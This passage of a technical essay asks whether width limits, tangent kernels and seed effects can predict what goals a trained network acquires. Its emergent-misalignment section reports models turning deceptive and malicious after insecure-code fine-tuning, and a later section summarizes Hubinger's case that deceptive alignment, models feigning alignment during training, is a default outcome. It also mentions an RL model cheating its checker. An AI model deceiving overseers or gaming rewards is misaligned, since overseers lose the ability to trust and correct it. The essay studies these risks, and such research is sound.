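Part of the reason is that the loss is bowl-shaped around the best learning rate, so an error of size b in the learning rate raises the loss by only about b². If b is 1%, the loss rises by around 0.01%, up to a constant factor. Ghosh and colleagues prove that tuning on a small model saves computation exactly when b² shrinks faster than the gap in loss between the finite and infinite networks.

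That condition can fail, even under muP. For a two-layer network trained to classify points in 64 dimensions as inside or outside a ball, the best learning rate was still changing with width at the largest widths tested. On another artificial task, it shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so tuning on smaller networks would have given the wrong value. Transfer also depends on the optimizer. In one set of transformers, Muon, a recent optimizer that spreads each update over many directions, gave less reliable transfer than Adam, and only about ten directions contributed equally at every width.

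### Two limits of depth

Large models are deep as well as wide. A transformer passes a vector h through a stack of L blocks, and each block adds its output F(h) to the vector:

new h = h + F(h)/L^α

The choice of α matters in the same way as the choice between dividing by √N and by N. Before training, the blocks' contributions have random signs, so they partly cancel. With 100 blocks and α = ½, each contribution is about 1/10 in size, and they add up to about 1. With α = 1, each is about 1/100, and they add up to about 0.1, a total that shrinks to zero as the stack gets deeper. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) explains that in an infinitely deep stack, h follows a jagged random path when α = ½ and a smooth curve when α = 1.

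Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, argue that α = ½ makes each block lazy. Their work, led by the chip maker Cerebras, is a detailed account of a developer applying these scalings to language models. Consider a block with two weights in sequence, so that F(h) = w₂w₁h. If training changes both weights by δ, the block's output changes by

(w₁δ + w₂δ + δ²) × h

Only the third term is nonlinear in the change. For the whole stack to learn at a steady rate, each block's contribution has to change by about 1/L. With α = 1, this requires δ to be about 1, so the third term is as large as the others. With α = ½, δ is about 1/√L, so the third term is a tenth the size of the others at 100 blocks and vanishes at infinite depth. The network as a whole still learns features, but each block responds linearly to changes in its own weights.

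Dey and colleagues trained models with up to 1.9 billion parameters. The table compares their largest models at two depths. The score is the average accuracy, in percent, on tests of common sense, knowledge and reading.

| Result | muP for width only | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Loss, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
| Score, 32 layers | 54.3 | 54.3 | 55.2 |
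| Score, 179 layers | 52.0 | 50.1 | 54.3 |

Setting α = 1 saves an estimated 12% of the computation at 32 layers and 34% at 179, compared with width-only muP. It was also the only choice of α that allowed the same learning rate to be reused reliably at depths from 2 to 128 layers.

Simon and colleagues take this work to show that the two limits lead to "qualitatively different solutions" in transformers, and they consider it unclear which limit is more important to study. The measurements support a narrower claim, because Dey and colleagues compared losses, scores and learning rates, and measured the disappearance of the nonlinear term only in a toy model. They did not test whether the two kinds of network generalize differently when more than one rule fits the training data.

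For transformers, the evidence on training efficiency currently favours α = 1. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) derives this value for any block with two or more trained layers, and reports that the best learning rate of a GPT-2-style model drifted with depth under α = ½. Greg Yang and colleagues had earlier preferred α = ½, arguing that it keeps the features in different layers diverse.

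The most complete theorem about training at infinite depth, by Yao and colleagues, also uses α = ½. It covers blocks with a single trained layer, whose output is already linear in its weights, so there is no δ² term to lose. Reusing the forward weights in the backward pass creates a correlation that contributes about 1/L² per layer, compared with 1/L for the main effect of training. Over 100 layers, the correlation's total contribution is about 1% of the main effect.

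To test this, they trained networks of width 128 on CIFAR-10 with an independent copy of the initial weights in the backward pass. Even at moderate depth, the loss curves nearly matched those from normal training. After 30 passes through the data, the distance from the theoretical limit still shrank in line with 1/L + 1/N as depth L and width N grew, which suggests that it doesn't matter whether width or depth goes to infinity first. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for networks without nonlinearities. Transformer blocks contain several trained layers, so the theorem of Yao and colleagues does not apply to them.

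According to *Sliding Networks* (2026), the joint limit of width and depth generally also depends on the optimizer. An architecture may therefore have no single infinite version from which to infer its goals.

### When the data outgrow the width

The order in which width and data go to infinity often matters, even when the order of width and depth doesn't. For example, the fraction n/(n + N) tends to 0 if the width N goes to infinity first, tends to 1 if the number of examples n does, and stays at ¾ if n is always 3N. Simon and colleagues point out that many quantities in learning theory depend on such ratios. An infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, for instance, so a limit that takes the size to infinity first cannot explain how the loss of real models depends on their size.

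Developers increase training data and parameters together. Dey and colleagues used the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, so their model with 32 layers and a width of 1,984 saw at least 30 billion tokens, or about 15 million per unit of width. This practice supports Christiano's objection that the NTK assumes too little data relative to the width, and is also a problem for limits with feature learning that hold the amount of training fixed as width grows.

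Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, analyse a limit in which the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples grows like d², in proportion to the number of weights. They argue that large language models operate in a similar regime. In their setting, a student network learns by ideal Bayesian inference from a teacher network with the same architecture.

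With too little data per weight, the student does not recover the teacher's weights. Past a threshold, its neurons begin to specialize and match the teacher's. As data per weight increases, specialization spreads from the early layers to later ones, and some neurons within a layer specialize before others. The features the student learns therefore depend on the ratio of data to weights, which is zero in any limit that takes the width to infinity first. If an agent needed more data per weight to learn features for coins than for walls, the difference might not appear in such a limit. Barbier and colleagues also found that practical training algorithms can get stuck at a worse solution even when there are enough data to reach the best one. Their theory describes trained networks, not how networks change during training.

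### Attention heads and experts

In a transformer, "width" can mean several things. Attention blocks contain heads, each of which moves information between words in its own way. In the 2023 experiments, Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and made each one larger, while Dey and colleagues fixed the size of each head at 64 and added more of them. Transformers widened in these two ways approach different infinite-width limits.

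Lénaïc Chizat shows in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) how the number of heads can matter. For a residual network with L blocks and M hidden units in each, the distance from the infinite limit is at most about

1/L + 1/√(ML)

up to constants that depend on the scaling rule and on the dimension of h. Depth can partly replace width here, since the network approaches the limit as L grows even if M is 1. In an attention block, M is the number of heads. With 100 blocks and M = 4,000, as in a modest feedforward layer, the second term is about 0.16%. With 64 heads it is 1.25%. If the constants are similar, attention is further from its limit than the rest of the network.

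However, the constants may be large, because h has thousands of dimensions in a language model. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) finds that the form of the limit itself depends on how the dimension of h compares with M × L. In the 32-layer model of Dey and colleagues, the feedforward layers are four times as wide as h, so M × L is 128 times the dimension of h.

If a choice between goals depended on a single attention head, a limit with infinitely many heads would miss it. Vaintrob conceded the same point about single neurons.

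Many leading models also contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each word to a few of many smaller networks called experts. Simon and colleagues list three things that can grow: the number of experts, their size, and the sparsity, or how few of them handle each word. If only their size grows, the router still chooses among a limited number of experts, and averaging over the neurons inside an expert does not smooth out that choice. A small change to an input could then send it to a different expert and change the output abruptly. Theorists have only begun to study how these limits interact.

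### Same loss, unfamiliar inputs

We can use these results to predict goals only if networks of different widths agree on inputs unlike those in training. Vyas and colleagues (2023) compared predictions on individual examples, which is a much stricter test than comparing losses, but the examples came from the same source as the training data. They measured the root-mean-square difference from the widest network. Even if that difference is 0.01, the outputs can differ by 1 on one input in 10,000. This measure also sets no limit on the difference for kinds of input that never occur in training.

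Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked images by how much the network learned them through its top few directions rather than through many minor ones. The easy images, learned mostly through the top directions, were largely the same at different widths, but the hard images overlapped less. The best learning rate for the easiest quarter of the images was the same at every width. For the hardest 5%, it fell as the networks got wider, and a learning rate taken from a small network gave clearly worse results. They warn that the same could happen whenever an evaluation is "out-of-distribution" and consists mainly of hard examples. But their hard images were ordinary photographs from the validation set, so the results give a reason to expect networks of different widths to differ on unfamiliar inputs but don't test whether they do.

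The test scores in *Don't be lazy* also show how an average can hide differences. At 32 layers, the model with muP for width only and the model with α = ½ both averaged 54.3%. The width-only model did better at choosing a sensible ending for a passage (53.3% to 51.7%), and the α = ½ model did better on yes-or-no questions (61.3% to 58.4%). Each difference is a little over twice its standard error, so chance may explain some of it.

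A direct test would be to train CoinRun agents at several widths under muP, move the coin, and see whether the share of levels in which they go to the coin settles as width grows. In the six-cue model it would, because the preference stops depending on width once the starting weights shrink at the right rate. If real agents did the same, developers could learn about a large agent's choice from a small one without solving the equations for the limit. If the share kept changing with width after training returns had converged across widths, similar training performance would be a poor guide to whether the agents had similar goals.

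## Whether fine-tuning is linear enough to predict changes in values

Developers give a language model much of its character after pretraining, by fine-tuning it on example conversations, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks with rewards. The kernel view is most likely to hold at this stage, because a pretrained model already has features for flattery, honesty, computer code and so on, while a random network's features have nothing to do with the task. If fine-tuning only reweights these existing features, we could calculate from the pretrained weights how training in one kind of situation will change the model's behaviour in another.

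### The tangent kernel at pretrained weights

We can compute the tangent kernel K, which measures how similar the output's gradients are at two inputs, from pretrained weights as well as from random ones. As before, one small step of gradient descent on input A changes the output on another input B by approximately

−η × K(B, A) × (error signal on A)

where the error signal is the rate at which the loss on A rises with the output. The kernel view needs K to stay nearly constant throughout fine-tuning, so that one kernel is enough to add up thousands of steps.

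We can follow a preference through this rule. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Suppose that in situation A a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and that the preferred answer is honest and the rejected one flattering. Take the output to be the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. DPO's error signal on this gap is

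−β / (1 + exp(β × (increase in the gap so far)))

where β is a setting, here 0.1. The signal starts at −0.05. Suppose the learning rate is such that the first step raises the gap on A by 0.02.

In situation B the user asks about a business plan, and K(B, A) is 0.6 times K(A, A), so the same step raises the gap on B by 0.012. If the honest and flattering answers to B were equally likely before the step, the honest one now has 50.3% of their combined probability. After 100 such steps it has about 76%. In a situation C where K(C, A) is −0.3 times K(A, A), the same 100 steps lower the honest answer's share from 50% to about 36%. The kernel therefore determines whether training on poems makes the model more or less honest elsewhere, and a developer could compute it before taking any steps.

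### Kernel regression compared with fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested how well this works on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They turned 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label, into missing-word problems. For a film review, for instance, the model had to complete "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible".

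Kernel regression at the pretrained weights reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks. With 64 examples per label and plain gradient descent, the accuracies in percent included these:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews (CR) | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
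| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

A kernel can solve a task even if fine-tuning solves it differently, so Malladi and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning itself showed kernel behaviour. On 8 tasks it consistently counted as doing so, but the thresholds, which they set by hand, were lenient. A linear approximation passed if it recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The features counted as fixed if the kernel's average relative change was below 2, so they would pass even if every entry in the kernel had doubled.

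The kernel's performance depended a good deal on how the task was worded. On tasks where it trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with the missing-word format, it trailed by up to 16 without it. The kernel did badly on TREC, possibly because the prompt was little more than a colon.

Malladi and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, fine-tuning becomes linear with fixed features in the infinite-width limit. The theorem assumes that, with a suitable prompt, the pretrained model's error signal on every example of the new task shrinks to zero as the width grows. This assumption largely explains the result, because a network that has almost solved a task barely needs to change. The assumption may hold when fine-tuning brings out something the model can already do when prompted. It is less plausible when developers want to change what the model does by default,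 since the error signal is then large from the start. For Adam, the theory covers only the early part of training and needs a different kernel, which replaces one of the two gradients with the signs of its entries.

### How preference training shifts probability between answers

Most alignment training changes the probabilities of whole answers, not of a few labels. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) extends the one-step rule to this case. Each step's effect on the log-probabilities is a product of the error signal, the current tangent kernel, and a factor that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. The kernel can change during training, and the paper assumes only that how strongly an example influences some examples compared with others stays fairly stable.

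Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked how likely various answers to 500 of the questions became. During instruction tuning, the probability of the intended answer kept rising. Rephrasings of it became more likely at first and then less likely, as the rule suggests. Early steps raise the probability of similar answers too, but once the error signal has shrunk, the growing probability of the intended answer lowers theirs. The correct answer to one training question also became more likely as a response to a different question. They propose that this causes some hallucinations.

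More strangely, DPO made the preferred answer less likely, along with the rejected answer and every other type of answer tracked in the experiment. The probability shifted to the text the model was already most likely to write, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63.

An example with three answers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 90%, the preferred answer 9% and the rejected answer 1%. A step that pushes down only the rejected answer raises the score of each other answer in proportion to its current probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 96%, 4% and 0.2%, so the preferred answer loses more than half of its probability. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, and in this example an equal push would more than make up for the loss. In a real model, the two answers consist of different tokens with different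 gradients, so the pushes need not offset each other. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply.

Penalizing bad answers to instil a value can therefore strengthen a habit that no one rated. Ren and Sutherland reduced the problem by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were less improbable when DPO began. Their theory led them to this remedy, which is some evidence for the theory. However, it predicted which probabilities would rise and fall in these experiments, not by how much, and all the answers came from the kinds of conversation used in training.

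### Nearly linear training without infinite width

Fine-tuning can be close to linear for reasons unrelated to width. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. They prove that this penalty limits how far the weights can move, and so how far the model can depart from its linear approximation.

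In a test on RoBERTa-base, a penalty of strength 10 cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 on a grammar task and reduced the discrepancy with the linear model from 1.47 to 1.12, with almost no loss of accuracy. On film reviews, penalties between 0.1 and 2 left a larger discrepancy than no penalty, although stronger ones reduced it. RoBERTa-base has only 125 million parameters. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a check for laziness on LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 60 times as large, but its theory is for the kernel of the output head.

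Long runs of reinforcement learning show a different kind of linearity. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained using an automatic checker that rewards correct answers. In the main run, a straight-line fit over time explained more than 70% of the variation in most individual weights. The log-probabilities of words in a fixed set of texts also moved nearly in straight lines. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a single direction of change in the weights captured most of the gain in performance.

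But a straight path in time doesn't imply a fixed kernel. If a single weight w grows at a constant rate and the output is w², the path is straight while the kernel, (2w)², keeps growing. Conversely, training with a fixed kernel on squared error follows exponential curves. Wang and colleagues do offer some evidence of the relevant kind of linearity, since the second-order part of the change in output was very small in a typical layer. Their proof that the direction of the updates stays nearly constant assumes lazy training, so it can't be used to show that lazy training occurs.

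They attribute the straight paths mainly to noise. A reward for the final answer gives little information about which of the many words in a response helped, so only frequent patterns remain after averaging over many steps. When they added noise to ordinary fine-tuning, the typical fit to a straight line rose from 0.43 to 0.58. The paths stayed straight when they raised the learning rate tenfold in reinforcement learning, so small updates are not the main explanation.

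The straight paths let them predict later models from earlier ones, but only over a limited range. When they extended the line from steps 0 and 300, the extrapolated models' performance on competition mathematics peaked around step 900 and then declined. This kind of forecast needs the first part of the run, and it can miss behaviour that begins later. If a model first finds a way to cheat the checker at step 800, the first 300 steps don't reward cheating and so don't directly push the model towards it. As with the CoinRun agent, the training data also depend on what the model does. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) addresses this by extending the one-step analysis to this kind of training.

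None of these results supports the infinite-width NTK, since in that limit pretraining would give a model no new features to reuse. A kernel at pretrained weights is therefore useful only if pretraining was not lazy, even if fine-tuning is. The limits with feature learning don't imply linear fine-tuning either. Under muP, features continue to move at infinite width as long as the new task's error signal doesn't vanish. In practice, researchers get the pretrained kernel by measuring the gradients of a finite network, and the validity of that measurement doesn't depend on any infinite-width limit.

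### Insecure code and unrelated harm

Emergent misalignment is a difficult test for any method of predicting values. Jan Betley and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and not disclose them to the user. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Models trained on secure code did not, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching.

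The kernel view may explain why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also makes it give malicious advice. Interpretability researchers have found features for a "misaligned persona" whose activation controls this effect. If both behaviours rely on such features, their gradients overlap, and a training step that makes one more likely also makes the other more likely. We should then be able to detect the overlap before fine-tuning.

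In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. For each example, they computed how well its loss gradient aligned with the loss gradients of harmful answers from the misaligned model. For plain gradient descent, the one-step rule uses this alignment to predict how much an example will promote the harmful answers. The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, where 0.5 is chance.

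| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

A forecaster would have had only the first column. The signal there was weak for Qwen, though a small average difference can add up over 6,000 examples, and it pointed the wrong way for Mistral. The gradients aligned strongly only once the model was already misaligned, so in this case gradient similarity could explain the spread afterwards but did not predict it.

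The jump in Mistral's score does not by itself prove that the kernel changed. Loss gradients include the error signal, which is larger on the secure examples after a model is fine-tuned on insecure code. The method also compresses the gradients heavily and uses only the last four blocks of the network, so it could have missed an overlap in earlier layers.

Gradients from before fine-tuning were more useful for a simpler problem. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to score 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, by their similarity to unsafe answers. They removed the most similar 20% and trained other models on the rest. The success rate of one automated attack on the models' safeguards fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing the examples that a language model judged least safe had little effect.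 Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and unrelated harm is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model and its state.

A cruder measure did better at predicting emergent misalignment itself. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the original model's hidden activations on 822 test prompts with its average activations on the fine-tuning data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the fine-tuning data drew more harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations recorded before narrow fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

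The tangent kernel multiplies the similarity of activations at each layer by the similarity of the backward signals. Li and colleagues did not measure the similarity of the backward signals, so their result supports the idea that the original features shape how misalignment spreads, but not the one-step rule itself. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. The distance also indicates where harm will appear but not whether a dataset will cause it, since secure code could be just as close to a given prompt as insecure code is.

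Misalignment also became less common when Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content. Across their changes of format, the average drop was 52.5%. The direction in activation space associated with misalignment was similar for bad medical and bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated for bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). There may therefore be no single "misaligned" direction whose overlap with new training data we could check.

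Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied a conditional form of emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves in some contexts and not in others. A fixed kernel can allow for this. Suppose training reinforces bad behaviour when a cue is present and good behaviour when it is absent. Updates along the gradient directions common to both cases largely cancel, while updates along the directions specific to the cue add up. To predict the result, we would need to know the cue and measure how strongly the original model's gradients respond to it. Reddy and colleagues tested only the standard form, which has no cue.

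Any such prediction also needs a reliable measure of the outcome. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They tested 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. A kernel could therefore predict the overall rate correctly and still be wrong about how the model would misbehave.

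A similarity fitted to data may work where a computed one fails. Brown and Young's method for their maze agents simulates gradient ascent on a few hidden variables, with settings that act as similarities between features such as colours and shapes. This is much like the one-step rule with a small fitted table in place of the kernel. The method also predicted the preferences of agents trained in ways it had not been fitted on. But fitting such a table for a language model's values would require fine-tuning and testing many models.

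### Alignment training that carries over

Good behaviour can also spread in surprising ways. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

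This looks bad for a theory in which training affects similar inputs most. But what matters to the kernel is the similarity of gradients, not of topics, and the variety of the training data also has an effect. Suppose the gradient of each case has two parts. One, with a squared length of 0.1, is common to all situations in which a certain value matters. The other, with a squared length of 0.9, is specific to the type of case. If all the training cases are of one type, kernel regression that moves their outputs by 1 moves the output on any other type of case by only 0.1. If there are 100 training cases, each of a different type, it moves the output on a new type by

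(100 × 0.1) / (100 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.92

The common part now accounts for most of the fit, because it adds up over the training cases while the specific parts do not.

So a fixed kernel could produce the pattern that Anthropic found if the advice covered many kinds of dilemma and the cases modelled on the test were much alike. But the lengths in this example were invented to match a known result, so the example is not a prediction. To make one, researchers would have to measure the gradients of the advice, the test cases and the audits before training, then use them to rank the datasets by how far their effects should spread. This no longer takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Reddy and colleagues processed nearly a million examples in about an hour on eight GPUs, though with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. Their results for insecure code suggest that the ranking could still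 be wrong if the relevant similarity develops only during training.

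## Whether the same training yields the same goal each time

A forecast of a model's values assumes that its training process has one typical result. But runs of the same process differ by chance. Each run's random number generator starts from a number called the seed, which determines the starting weights, the order of the training examples and, in reinforcement learning, the actions the agent tries. If different seeds can lead to different goals, a theory that leaves out the seed can at best give the probability of each goal.

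### Why chance averages out in wide networks

In the mean-field limit, each neuron's starting weights are drawn at random, but the network's output is an average over all N neurons. Two averages over 10,000 draws from the same distribution differ by only about 1%, up to a constant. Each neuron's updates depend on the other neurons only through the network's output, so the neurons in two such networks receive nearly the same updates and stay alike as populations. At infinite width, both networks start from the same density of neurons and follow the same equation. If the data and their order are fixed, training therefore always produces the same function, with the same response to a coin in an unusual place. If the steps are very small and every example is fresh, as in the theorems of Mei and colleagues, the effect of the order averages out too.

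The lazy limit is different, because dividing by √N leaves an untrained network with a random output of about one at any width. Training corrects this random function on the training inputs and inputs that resemble them, but not elsewhere. For example, if only the last layer learns and the only training input has label 1, the trained output at a new input has a mean of k and a standard deviation of √(1 − k²) over random starts, where k is the kernel value between the two inputs. About 2% of infinitely wide networks give a negative output at the new input when k = 0.9, and 28% do when k = 0.5. Making the initial output zero, for example by subtracting it, removes this disagreement between trained networks, since the kernel is the same for every start.

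We can test this by training networks with several seeds at each of several widths and counting how often networks of the same width disagree on inputs where the candidate goals conflict. Suppose a network that learns features has, at width 100, the same average output of 0.5 and the same spread as the lazy network with k = 0.5. Its spread should halve each time the width quadruples, so the share of seeds with a negative output should fall from 28% to 12% at width 400 and 1% at width 1,600. In the lazy network, the share should stay at 28%. The closer the average is to zero, the wider the feature-learning network must be to reach the same agreement. An average of 0.05 instead of 0.5 requires a hundred times the width.

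Vyas and colleagues confirmed this shrinkage only on ordinary test inputs. The limit theorems also hold for a fixed length of training, and training can amplify small differences. If the difference between two networks doubles every 1,000 steps, a 1% difference at a width of 10,000 becomes as large as the output itself after about 6,600 steps. At a width of a million, the difference would start at 0.1% and take about 10,000 steps to grow that large, so a hundredfold increase in width would add only about 3,300 steps.

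### Runs that differ only in their seed

In a classic demonstration that random seeds can matter, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen in 2019 fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had evidently learned to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared their words, a shortcut that rarely caused errors in training.

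A team at Google led by Alexander D'Amour reported the same pattern in 2020 for image recognition, medical imaging and other uses. They called it underspecification, meaning that the training process does not determine which of many equally accurate models it returns, and that those models differ under conditions the usual test data do not cover.

Reinforcement learning can make runs differ more. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, 60 times on the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. Most prompts asked about the model itself or posed moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Zhong ran 30 seeds with each of two wordings of the reward request.

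All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, while others professed love for the universe, wrote like a Party loyalist, or produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen, made by Alibaba, while the trained ones called themselves anything from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Many of them also answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims of consciousness hard to interpret. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project. The set-up also favours divergence because the model sets its own reward, so a chance shift in its preferences changes what the next step reinforces.

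The starting weights in these runs were identical, so the differences must have come largely from the answers that each run happened to sample. Averaging over neurons does nothing to remove that kind of chance. The research group Geodesic, in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, lists "rich-get-richer" dynamics among the effects it studies, and a small calculation shows how these can arise even under a fixed reward. Suppose an agent can do A, B or something useless. A and B each earn a reward of 1. Policy gradient ascent changes an option's score at a rate of

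(probability of the option) × (its reward − the average reward)

If the agent starts by trying A 2% of the time and B 1%, A's score rises twice as fast, and its growing lead makes it rise faster still. By the time the agent earns the reward 99% of the time, it chooses A about 50 times as often as B, although the reward never favoured A.

Now suppose A and B both start at 1% and each step uses 64 attempts, as in Zhong's runs. The first batch has a 25% chance of containing A but not B, and the same chance of containing B but not A. Larger batches would make the runs more alike, but more neurons would not.

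### High and low path dependence

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger based an argument about deceptive alignment on this question. Deceptively aligned models, which Carlsmith calls schemers, behave the same way in training as aligned ones, so Hubinger argues from inductive bias and considers two accounts of it.

With high path dependence, separate runs can converge to very different models, and what a network learns early affects what it can easily learn later. Hubinger's evidence for this includes the BERT runs and the fact that the same reinforcement learning set-up sometimes learns its task and sometimes learns almost nothing. With low path dependence, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution regardless of the path they take. Hubinger's evidence for this is grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison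 of gradient descent with random sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both quite possible.

The argument about deception depends on whether paths matter. If they do, we have to ask how many changes lead to each kind of model and how much each change improves performance, since gradient descent favours steep improvement. The order of the changes is also decisive, because a model that comes to understand its training while its goal is still a crude proxy can earn full reward straight away by acting as if it had the intended goal. Training then puts little pressure on the goal to change. If paths do not matter, we compare only the finished models, and the result depends on simplicity, which may favour schemers because their goals can be very simple. Hubinger concludes that deception is the default outcome either way, but the second argument relies on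 a kind of simplicity that, as discussed earlier, nobody has measured.

If path dependence is low, nearly every run of a given training process would produce a deceptive model, or nearly none would. If it is high, developers may be able to influence the outcome early in training, but a safe model from one run is weak evidence that the next run will also produce one.

A deterministic infinite-width limit fits neither picture exactly. It removes the effect of chance, but the features a network forms early in training can still determine what it learns later. When asked about intermediate cases, Hubinger allowed for this one, in which similar runs agree with one another and their early behaviour still predicts where they end up.

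### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young's maze experiments, mentioned above, are the most systematic study of history in this sense. In each 8 × 8 maze, an agent had to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Every agent trained on one goal for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second goal for 3 million more. For 190 of the 298 agents, at least one training stage also included a worthless distractor.

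For the 276 tests, Brown and Young paired up 24 objects in every possible way, including a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, and ran each agent 100 times per pair. An agent could easily have wandered about, or preferred red crosses to blue rings, blue rings to black diamonds and black diamonds to red crosses. The scores described earlier, which predicted 89.7% of the held-back choices, leave no room for such cycles. They set the probability of choosing object A over object B at

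1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If an agent picks A over B three times as often as B over A, and B over C by the same ratio, it must pick A over C nine times as often as C over A, even though training never rewarded this consistency between pairs.

Hubinger's talk mentions a classifier that always uses colour when colour and shape conflict. These agents relied mostly on shape. The cross was the strongest cue, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond had a strong preference for red things and only a weak one for diamonds.

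Agents also kept some of their earlier preferences. An agent trained to pursue blue diamonds and then crosses of another colour still valued blue objects and diamonds more than an agent trained only on the crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the new feature gained much less value than it would have otherwise, which resembles gradient starvation. In that case, reversing the two stages changed the final preferences considerably, but when the goals shared no features, the order had no strong effect.

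### Why an early goal can end up on top

To predict these preferences from the training history alone, Brown and Young replaced the network's 4.8 million weights with 10 latent variables, w. An object's value is φ · Sw, where φ marks its colour and shape and S is a table of numbers common to all agents. They simulate training by gradient ascent on w. Without a distractor, each step on a goal g moves w in the single direction Sᵀφ_g, and the steps cease when the value of g reaches a target set by the model. Carried to that point, training moves w to the nearest place at which g has the right value, which is a projection. The value of any object x changes as follows:

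new value of x = old value of x + [k(x, g) / k(g, g)] × (target − old value of g)

where k(x, g) = φₓ · SSᵀφ_g measures the similarity of two objects. A linear learner with fixed features does exactly this. It is the kernel regression formula for a single training example, with the result of the earlier training in place of the initial output.

Suppose two goals have a similarity of 0.5, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself. Both start with a value of zero, and training on a goal aims to bring its value to 1. Training on the first goal raises its value to 1 and the second's to 0.5. Training on the second goal then raises its value by the remaining 0.5, which raises the first goal's value by half as much, to 1.25. The agent now values the first goal more than the second, although it was trained on the second most recently. If the agent had trained only on the second goal, the first would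 have a value of 0.5.

If the two goals are a red diamond and a red cross, and all features are equally strong and unrelated to one another, we can split these values among the features:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

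The second row reproduces the main observations that the diamond keeps its value, red gains, and the cross gets half the value it would have had alone. The red diamond's total is 1.25, as before.

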